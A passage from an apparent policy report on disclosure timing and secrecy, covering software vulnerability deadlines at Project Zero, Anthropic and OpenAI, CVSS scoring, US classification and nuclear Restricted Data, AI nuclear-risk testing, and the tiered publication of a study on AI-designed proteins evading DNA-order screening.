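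Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, allowed twice as long. Its *90+30 policy*, from 2021, gave a maker 90 days to release a patch and then gave users 30 days to install it before the team published the details. If the maker released a patch on day 47, the team published on day 77. If the maker missed the deadline, the team normally published on day 90. For flaws that attackers were already using, the maker had seven days instead of 90.

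Vendors mostly met Project Zero's deadline for fixing flaws. Security Magazine reported in 2020 that they had fixed 97.7% of the flaws under the policy. But there was no comparison group without a deadline, and the team often reports flaws to large companies that can spare staff to fix them.

A patch may also take a long time to reach users. When a chip maker repairs its software, for example, each phone maker still has to add the repair to its own. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would say, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product contained it and when the deadline expired. Phone makers would then know to ask for the patch. The notice contains no technical detail, which puts it on the second rung of the ladder of detail, and Willis argued that it would not help attackers. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), a post on security expert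 Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, expressed mixed feelings about the change. The notice does create some attention hazard because it shows attackers where to look, and this matters more as AI makes flaws easier to find.

In November 2026, Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that Project Zero would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it and would no longer give users an extra 30 days to install the patch. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so Silvanovich thinks the extra 30 days gave people a false sense of secrecy. The team is shortening the deadline gradually because some makers cannot yet fix flaws that fast.

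### How CVSS turns a flaw into a number

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but the formula in version 3.1 is easier to follow and still widely used.

Suppose a flaw in a library's catalogue lets anyone on the internet read every borrower's record, but not change or delete anything. An assessor chooses a value for each property of the flaw, and CVSS assigns each value a number.

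| Property | Value for the library flaw | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | Anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | 0.77 |
| Account needed | None | 0.85 |
| Action needed from a user | None | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity (altered data) | None | 0 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

The first four numbers measure how easy the attack is, and the last three measure its effect:

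*ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89*

*effect = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] ≈ 3.60*

The sum is about 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or higher are "critical". If the attack worked only after a librarian opened a link, the score would fall to 6.5, or "medium". If instead the attacker could also alter and delete all the records, the score would rise from 7.5 to 9.8.

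CVSS adds how easy a flaw is to exploit to the effect of exploiting it. A publisher should keep the two apart, because effect is part of severity, while ease mostly influences how likely misuse is. The base score also leaves out how many organisations use the software, what they use it for and how long a repair would take. The same flaw scores 7.5 whether it is in one village library or every hospital in a country. Organisations can adjust the score for their own circumstances and for known attacks, but many rely on the published number.

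In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues complain that people treat this technical rating as a measure of risk, and that its designers never properly justified the formula. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci compared scores with records of real attacks and found that fixing flaws just because they had high scores was no better than choosing flaws at random. Attack tools for sale on criminal markets were a much better sign of danger.

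### Grading the audience

Under the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST also maintains, the sender labels a message to tell recipients how far they may pass it on. The labels do not rate flaws. Version 2.0, from 2022, has five labels.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients |
| Amber+strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
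| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force. A recipient who ignores one mainly risks not getting the next warning, which matters to a security team that depends on warnings but would do little to deter somebody who intends to sell the information. The protocol also doesn't help the sender choose a label. But thousands of organisations already know what "amber" means, so they don't have to negotiate terms in an emergency. The US health department had no such shared terms when it considered sending the influenza methods to selected readers.

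### When a government keeps a flaw secret

Intelligence agencies look for flaws too, and may prefer to use them for spying. The US government decides which flaws to keep secret through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter it published in 2017. Officials from about ten departments and agencies consider how widely people use the affected product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and whether a patch would work. They weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement, and consider the effects on companies and foreign relations. If they keep a flaw secret, they reconsider the decision every year.

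These are sensible questions, but outsiders can't see how officials answer them. Agencies can also leave out flaws they obtained under certain confidentiality agreements. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year but didn't say how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share it disclosed.

The best-known failure concerns EternalBlue, an attack tool based on a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which the National Security Agency kept secret and reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. Many organisations had still not installed the patch in May, when the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

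### Does publication lead to attacks?

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraș used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone published them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After publication, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. So secrecy had let a few attackers work without much resistance, and publication then brought in many more. The study doesn't cover flaws that nobody attacked before publication, which are probably the great majority.

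*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that finders published in full with flaws they disclosed through restricted channels. Full publication made attacks start sooner and reach more organisations, but did not change their total number. Finders chose how to disclose each flaw, so some of the difference in attacks may come from differences between the flaws.

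However, publication seems to make companies patch flaws faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. Companies also patched severe flaws faster. These results support the usual compromise of giving the company a head start and then publishing on a fixed date.

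### How often do others find the same flaw?

The right length for the head start depends on how soon someone else is likely to find the flaw. Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of this.

| | Ablon and Bogart (RAND) | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | More than 200 that a private group had found and exploited | More than 4,300 in two browsers, Android and a cryptography library |
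| What counted as rediscovery | Someone else found the flaw and made it public | Someone else reported the same flaw |
| Rediscovered within a year | About 5.7% | 15 to 20% |

Neither RAND nor Herr, Schneier and Morris could observe attackers directly. The RAND figure misses anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet, including other spies. It is also based on flaws found by skilled specialists, which may be unusually hard to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular products that many people were searching for flaws, often for rewards, so their figure may be too high for obscure software.

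Both studies also predate AI models that can search code for flaws. Silvanovich says that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. The lack of a rate is a serious gap because both organisations cite rediscovery as a reason for shorter deadlines. Rediscovery is probably rising, since people who run similar models on the same code will tend to find the same flaws, but we can't estimate the size of the rise from the old percentages.

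Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of finding a flaw within 90 days, spread evenly over that time. Their chance of finding it within 30 days is about 7%, so users are safer if a shorter deadline gets the software's maker to patch the flaw in 30 days. But if the maker still needs 90 days, publishing the flaw on day 30 lets every attacker use it for 60 days before a patch exists. Setting shorter deadlines is therefore a bet that makers can write patches faster with AI's help.

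### How AI developers disclose the flaws their models find

Anthropic made this bet three days after Project Zero. It now grades its deadlines by severity.

| | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
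| Wait before contacting an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days if the maintainer (whoever looks after the software) is making progress. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so an overworked maintainer could gain 15 days by rating a flaw "medium". Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to flaws that no human has reviewed.

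Anthropic has not enforced its old deadline strictly. In November 2026 it had still not published some serious flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

The delays are partly due to the number of flaws AI now finds. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within weeks. Partners at first had to keep their findings within the programme, but Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed the rules to let partners warn regulators, maintainers and the public.

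Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic published these totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that its models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
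| Patched | 629 |

Only about 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch. The true share is uncertain because some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, and some of the unchecked reports are probably false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company had recently lowered some totals after finding many duplicates among its own reports. Even when a patch exists, it protects only the users who install it.

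In May, 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were patched, or about 14%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* called it a big problem that Anthropic gave so few details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic's own update had already said that details would endanger users and that its 90-day window had barely begun, and both points were reasonable in May. By November, many of the early reports had passed the deadline, but the share of all reported flaws with a patch was still low, so the time limit can't fully explain the low patch rate. Anthropic also said that maintainers have too much work, which is more convincing because several had asked it to slow down.

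The company said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases and makes a 30-day deadline look easier to meet than it is.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is looser and sets no fixed timetable. The company normally publishes a flaw only when the software's maker agrees, but it may publish without agreement if attackers are using the flaw, the maker doesn't respond or seems unlikely to act, or the public interest requires it. It can also warn government agencies instead of the public. This flexibility suits flaws that take unusually long to repair, but outsiders can't tell when a disclosure is late, and makers have less reason to hurry.

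### Does greater severity mean faster publication?

In biology, a more severe finding is usually a reason to withhold more information for longer. Software seems to work the opposite way, since Anthropic sets the shortest disclosure deadline for the most severe flaws. A patch can end the danger, and the threat of publication speeds up the patch.

Silvanovich disagrees that severity should set the deadline, because severity affects how much users would suffer but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. This is a fair objection to using severity to estimate the likelihood of rediscovery. However, if two flaws are equally likely to be found and equally quick to fix, fixing the more severe one first prevents more harm. Anthropic's severity grades help a maintainer with 40 reports decide where to start. Project Zero needs such grades less because it reports only flaws of substantial severity.

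The most severe flaws can also stay secret for longer than usual. In mid-2017, researchers told processor makers about Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of most modern processors. The public did not hear of them until January 2018. Project Zero had made an exception to its deadline, and Silvanovich says it may do so again for hardware. Anthropic agrees on individual timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws in specifications that many products follow.

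In August 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind perhaps 70% of websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. A coalition of maintainers, companies and governments then kept both secret for two months while it prepared patches and other defences.

Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the five-stage plan that OpenAI drew from this experience:

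1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a fix.
2. Organisations that need time to protect others, such as hosting companies, get early notice.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. The patch and public guidance come out, and the coalition helps people install it.

Maintainers decide which organisations to tell early, based on each one's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each gets only the detail its work requires, which may be signs of an attack to watch for or a working demonstration. This graded scheme is much like the Frontier Model Forum's, except that every restriction is meant to end within months.

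The flaws stayed secret until the night before the official patch was released. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, judged the process a model until it broke down at the last moment. As news spread, the security company Cloudflare saw early attacks, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*. Some Dutch and Finnish agencies took their websites offline. The two months of preparation still helped, because the patch was ready almost as soon as attackers learned of the flaws. If the coalition had published in August, website owners would have had no patch to install.

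## What does the classification of state and nuclear secrets teach?

Governments keep some information secret for decades, whereas a software flaw usually needs secrecy only for the weeks or months until a patch is ready. Governments were also grading information by the damage its disclosure could cause long before anyone scored software flaws. In the United States, most of the classification rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order still applied in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification.

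### Three levels of damage

The order has three classification levels. Information belongs at a given level if its unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause" the damage shown here for that level.

| Level | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| Confidential | "damage to the national security" |
| Secret | "serious damage to the national security" |
| Top Secret | "exceptionally grave damage to the national security" |

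The official who classifies the information must be "able to identify or describe" the damage. The order doesn't define "serious" or "exceptionally grave" damage by a number of deaths or dollars, so these terms are about as vague as the Frontier Model Forum's "very high-magnitude".

Officials can classify information that meets one of these definitions only if the government owns or controls it, or had it produced. The subject must also be in one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction, cryptology, weaknesses in infrastructure, and scientific matters related to national security. Officials may not use classification to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The Forum's private tier has no such rule, although it covers both dangerous and commercially valuable material.

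Under the order, an official with significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and one who is unsure of the level must choose the lower. The Forum, by contrast, restricts information when its experts disagree.

Each level has its own handling rules. To read a classified document, a person needs a security clearance for that level, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know the contents for their work. A Top Secret clearance requires a more thorough background check than a Secret one. Staff can keep Confidential papers in an approved safe, but Top Secret papers generally need extra protection, such as an alarm or regular inspections by guards. The AI schemes described so far cover who may see a finding in much more detail than how those people must store it.

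Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that meets the standard for classification. This rule addresses papers that gather, say, 20 scattered public facts into a working plan.

### When secrets expire

The official must set a date or event that ends the secrecy. If no earlier date is possible, the limit is 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. The only exceptions are key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction and information that would identify a human source.

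Records of permanent historical value become public automatically at the end of their 25th year, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency head can exempt specific information, for example if it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, weaken American cryptology or reveal a current vulnerability. Most exempted records open after 50 years, and agencies need special approval to keep others closed for 75 years or longer.

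When secrecy has an expiry date, the agency has to justify extending it, so people who want the information don't have to argue for its release. The Forum's preset time limit on vulnerabilities has the same advantage.

### Restricted Data

A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, governs nuclear secrets. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the Act defines this category as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

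Under the executive order, information is unclassified until an official classifies it. The Act reverses this for nuclear information by covering "all data", so lawyers often call such information "born secret" no matter who produces it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also prohibits automatic declassification, so the information doesn't become public after 25 years.

"Born secret" is a slight exaggeration for private research. Under *§ 1045.90* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Energy Department can classify information produced privately, without a government contract, only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides to do so in writing. They can't delegate the decision, and the department must announce it publicly but doesn't have to reveal any details.

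An Energy Department booklet, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, explains that people saw nuclear weapons as so uniquely destructive that slowing their spread required extraordinary measures. This is the strongest form of the argument from severity. Two episodes, one before the law existed and one under it, show how much secrecy can achieve.

### The physicists' silence in 1939 and 1940

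In early 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared a German bomb and asked colleagues not to publish measurements that could help show whether a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its results in *Nature*, and the American groups then published theirs. Within days of the Paris team's April paper, German physicists alerted their government to the possible uses of nuclear energy. The agreement could work only if every team took part, so a single refusal ended it, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

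The second attempt worked better. In 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on uranium fission to a committee before printing them. Because the committee could stop a paper at the journal, it didn't need every physicist to show restraint. Some authors submitted their papers and agreed to wait. Journals printed several of these after the war with their original dates, so the authors could still show that they had been first. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommends that AI developers similarly store withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories.

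The best-known success of nuclear secrecy came when Fermi's group withheld a measurement showing that graphite was promising for use in reactors. German physicists made their own measurement, got a misleading result and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because the German project had many other problems and some of its scientists suspected that impurities in the graphite had caused the misleading result.

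Secrecy about fission research protected the details, but it also created an attention hazard by drawing notice to the subject. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland was a journalist with little scientific training and no security clearance. He had pieced the article together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government argued that it contained Restricted Data and asked a court to stop publication.

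Judge Robert Warren agreed in March, although he accepted that the article was not a recipe for a bomb. He reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would restrict press freedom, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. This argument from irreversibility also favours withholding a severe finding.

The order stayed in force for about six months. Other people worked out similar ideas, and in September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied the subject as a hobby. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the government can keep privately produced information secret in this way.

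The lawsuit may have made the hazard worse. It brought national attention to an obscure magazine, and the government's objections suggested that Morland was largely right. No public evidence shows that the article helped a country build a weapon, but such evidence would be hard to find. A would-be bomb maker also needs nuclear material and large industrial plants, so secrecy about the design was never the only protection.

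The Atomic Energy Act works best on people who have clearances, jobs and contracts to lose. It is much weaker against outsiders who can reconstruct a secret from public facts, and AI models will likely enable more people to do this.

### How much do governments over-classify?

Most classification decisions repeat earlier ones. An "original" decision makes new information secret, while a "derivative" decision marks a document that copies or summarises information already classified. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President* counted 58,501 original decisions that year and estimated 49 million derivative ones, or about 840 for each original. It put the government's cost at $18.39 billion, plus $1.49 billion for private contractors.

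Newer totals are missing or unreliable. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification*, a critique from September 2026, the office has published no government-wide count of decisions since 2017 because agencies' data were too poor. The spending they reported on security clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024, and the office couldn't tell whether the spending or the accounting had changed.

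Nobody knows what share of secrets should be public. In 2017, government staff and others with access to classified information formally challenged 721 classification decisions, and reviewers overturned 58 of them (8%) at least in part. But the challenged decisions were not a random sample. The Defense Department accounted for 677 of the challenges and six large intelligence agencies for only three, which may mean that staff at those agencies rarely use the process.

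The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes inspections that found errors in 34% of 161 classified documents. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which doesn't show that a document should have been public. More worryingly, eight of the nine classification guides inspectors examined were deficient. Staff use these guides to decide whether new documents contain classified information, so one vague guide can lead to thousands of unnecessary secrets.

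Over-classification can harm security as well as public debate. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) warns that over-classification slows the sharing of intelligence about threats from countries such as China and Russia. The board also complains that some of the 9/11 Commission's records are still secret, against the commission's wishes.

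The right to appeal helps little if nobody hears the appeals. In August 2026, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting for the panel that makes the final decision on declassification, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. An AI developer that promises to review its withheld findings could easily build up a similar backlog, and a fixed release date would avoid that.

Defenders of classification reply that some secrets are worth the cost. If secrecy prevented even one nuclear attack, it would justify many years of spending. In July 2026, President Trump said that one of his officials, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a former official who warned that careless declassification could expose cyber exploits, endanger relations with other countries and get people killed.

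This is a good argument for protecting the most dangerous material, but not for keeping millions of routine secrets. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart argued that people stop respecting classification when the government classifies everything. Keeping so many secrets also requires giving many people access to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* mentions one result, WikiLeaks' publication of more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents. A scheme for AI findings would probably protect its top tier better if it kept that tier small.

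### Nuclear tests of AI models

Classification already limits what AI developers can learn and publish about nuclear risks. A good test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may require Restricted Data. A developer can't publish test questions that contain such data, and employees without a clearance can't read them.

OpenAI used only unclassified information when it tested its o1 model for nuclear risks, which limited its ability to assess particular steps in weapons development, according to its report on the model. Anthropic instead works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), Anthropic said these risks are hard for a company to evaluate alone because nuclear information is so sensitive.

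Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the two had worked together for over a year, including on how to use Anthropic's Claude models safely in top secret settings. They also built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs and checked the classifier's judgements on made-up conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The developers tested it on more than 300 such conversations.

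Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* announced that the classifier was already in use and that the company would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic also published the classifier's accuracy, which was 96% in preliminary tests. It has been less open about the models themselves. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it did not publish the results of NNSA's evaluations, and that NNSA gave the company only general measures and guidance.

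Unlike in the Forum's scheme, the government holds the most sensitive information from nuclear-risk tests of AI models, and even the developer sees only a summary. The people who judge severity therefore know the relevant secrets and have no AI product to sell. But the public learns almost nothing about the results. NNSA could help by publishing a short statement on each model it tests, like the independent statements that STREAM accepts for withheld evidence.

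A capable model might assemble public facts much as Morland did in the *Progressive* case, and do so for anyone who asked. The Act defines Restricted Data so broadly that the model's answer might qualify, even if the developer never trained the model on a secret.

### Secrecy and export controls in 2026

The US government has begun to classify some of its own AI work. Defense One (2026) reported that a presidential directive in June 2026 called for a classified process for testing advanced models, and that the National Security Agency would decide which ones qualify as "covered frontier models". The tests would inform a voluntary framework for AI developers.

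The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). That month, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers had criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

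There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since publishing them could show attackers what the NSA fears most and let developers train their models to do well on them. The framework's basic rules seem much less likely to help an attacker, and without seeing them, outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying the framework fairly.

The government also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Less than three weeks later, the government agreed to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). These controls applied to products, so they are not an example of the government restricting a research finding.

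By early December 2026, the government was not publicly known to have classified an AI company's own research finding, although such a decision might itself be secret. The executive order gives officials little power over a finding that a company funds itself and keeps private. Officials have more power over government contractors, who must protect any information they believe needs classification and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Outside nuclear science, the government therefore depends largely on companies' cooperation, as it did when two AI developers told it about weaknesses in widely used cryptography before telling the public.

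## How was a study of AI-designed toxins published in tiers?

In 2012, US officials failed to find a way to send the withheld influenza methods to selected scientists. In October 2025, *Science*, one of the journals in that dispute, published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft's Paraphrase Project. Only people approved by a nonprofit organisation can get the study's most sensitive data and code. The team quickly and quietly fixed the flaw it had found, as security specialists would, and then took well over a year to decide what to publish.

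### A gap in the screening of DNA orders

A scientist who designs a protein on a computer usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies check the customer's identity and compare the order with the sequences of known toxins and viruses. AI design tools weaken the second check because they can change a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar, while keeping the protein's predicted shape, and perhaps its effect, the same.

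In October 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tried this with the poison ricin, using only freely available AI tools. The screening software at two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, missed thousands of the reworded versions.

The project then expanded to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. The team generated more than 75,000 variants and ran them through four screening tools. At first, some of the tools flagged hardly any of the variants that seemed most likely to work. After the fixes, the tools still missed about 3% of those variants.

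The team did all of this on computers and never made the proteins, so it could only predict which would be toxic. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University called the risk serious but pointed out that producing a useful amount of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the variants might not be practical to make.

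Later laboratory work supports some of this caution. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested the approach on harmless proteins and found that the design tools in common use in early 2024 were not yet powerful enough to rewrite a protein reliably. The flaw was therefore probably less dangerous than one would infer from the number of missed variants. But these results came out only in 2025, when the team had already been debating disclosure for more than a year, and they don't show what newer tools can do.

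### Who learned of the flaw, and when

Horvitz and three of his co-authors described the order of disclosure in a Microsoft podcast. Horvitz's project page, *The Paraphrase Project*, dates the first confidential report to 27 October 2023.

| Date | Audience | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Two DNA companies | Reworded ricin sequences to test |
| Soon afterwards | A few trusted contacts, some of them in government | The confidential report |
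| Until mid-2024 | Screening companies and biosecurity organisations in the project | What they needed to test and fix the software |
| About July 2024 | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium | The flaw, the fixes and where to get the updated software |
| December 2024 | The public | A preprint that left out much of the detail |
| October 2025 | The public | The *Science* paper, with a lot of the detail restored |

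A biosecurity official at the White House's science office described the flaw as the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. In 2024 the team told the Consortium, an association of more than 40 companies and other organisations in 10 countries. The Consortium's role was much like that of a software maker in coordinated disclosure, except that the team set no public deadline. The team hardly needed one, because the companies were eager to fix the problem.

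Wittmann said that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two, and that the team then spent between 18 months and two years deciding what to put in the paper. The "week or two" probably refers to the initial repair for ricin. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that the confidential work on testing and fixes took 10 months, and most of the Consortium's members learned of the flaw only at the end. Anyone could have combined the same free AI tools during that time, so some companies were exposed for much longer than two weeks.

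The delay after July 2024 was less dangerous because the Consortium's members had the fixes. It mainly kept other researchers from checking the work or building on it. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the Consortium's board, noted that the design tools in the study were two years old by the time the paper came out. He would like the study repeated every six months. If agreeing on how to publish each round took as long as it did for this study, three more rounds of testing would be finished before the first could be published.

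### Why the experts disagreed

The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, and got conflicting advice. Some thought nobody should ever share this kind of information, because an engineered flu, for example, could be catastrophic. Others thought nobody could build defences without the information.

The first public version was a cautious preprint from December 2024, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The manuscript for *Science* also left out sensitive details and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked for some of them. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, the journal rejected the first submission because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team was trying to prevent attackers from reproducing its designs. Checking the result and misusing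 it require largely the same details, so better wording could not have satisfied both the reviewers and the most cautious advisers.

At a National Academies workshop on publishing computational biology, Diggans described the earlier review of the project's report. He had noticed that reviewers' opinions tended to follow their own tolerance for risk. The most risk-averse reviewers could have an outsized influence, because authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

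This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, applied to each detail of a paper. Suppose eight reviewers each independently object to one harmless detail in ten. If one objection is enough to remove a detail, the paper loses 57% of its harmless details, but if three are needed, it loses about 4%. Diggans's observation suggests that real objections are less independent than this. One very cautious reviewer may object to most of the paper, and then how much the public sees depends largely on who is on the panel.

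The disagreement was hard to settle with evidence. As Diggans told the workshop, researchers can't make the proteins in a laboratory to test whether they would be excellent weapons. He wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and formal norms about which ones are significant.

Another speaker, Nick Sofroniew, had found it much easier to get reviewers to agree. His company, EvolutionaryScale, had asked outside experts to assess one of its protein models against set criteria, such as whether the model lowered barriers to misuse. It told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones, which Sofroniew thought might explain the consensus. But his reviewers were judging a model from which the company had removed much of the viral data, while Diggans's were judging a description of a security flaw, so the two cases are only loosely comparable. The instruction also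 works poorly for severe risks, which are often hypothetical until it is too late to act. Reviewers following it would probably have dismissed a warning about mirror bacteria, for example.

Navaie has since proposed a procedure that would supply some of the norms Diggans asked for. For every restriction, a committee would sign a form stating who could misuse the material, how plausible and how large the harm is, whether a milder measure would work, which level of disclosure applies and when to reconsider the restriction. A public log would record the kind of material withheld and the names of the members who signed, and anyone could challenge the decision. Reviewers would still differ in how much risk they tolerate, but the most cautious one would have to give reasons that others could answer.

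### Three restricted tiers

The authors sorted the withheld material with help from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the authors, said in the Microsoft podcast that they asked what someone might do with each item and whether publishing it would change the risk. They compared this with what the same person could do by setting up the free AI tools without help.

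| Restricted material | How much it might help someone planning harm | Why an honest researcher might want it |
|---|---|---|
| The reworded sequences | A bit, by saving the work of generating them | To test another screening tool |
| The sequences and their screening results | Quite a bit more, by showing which ones the software flagged | To check the study's figures |
| The code | Possibly a lot, by providing the whole process ready-made | To reproduce the study or build better screening |

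The material in every tier could help someone obtain the same toxins, so the worst case is much the same throughout. The tiers therefore reflect marginal uplift, or how much the material adds to what someone could already do. The severity of the possible harm explains only why the authors restricted anything at all. The Frontier Model Forum's rule for trusted networks is based on severity instead.

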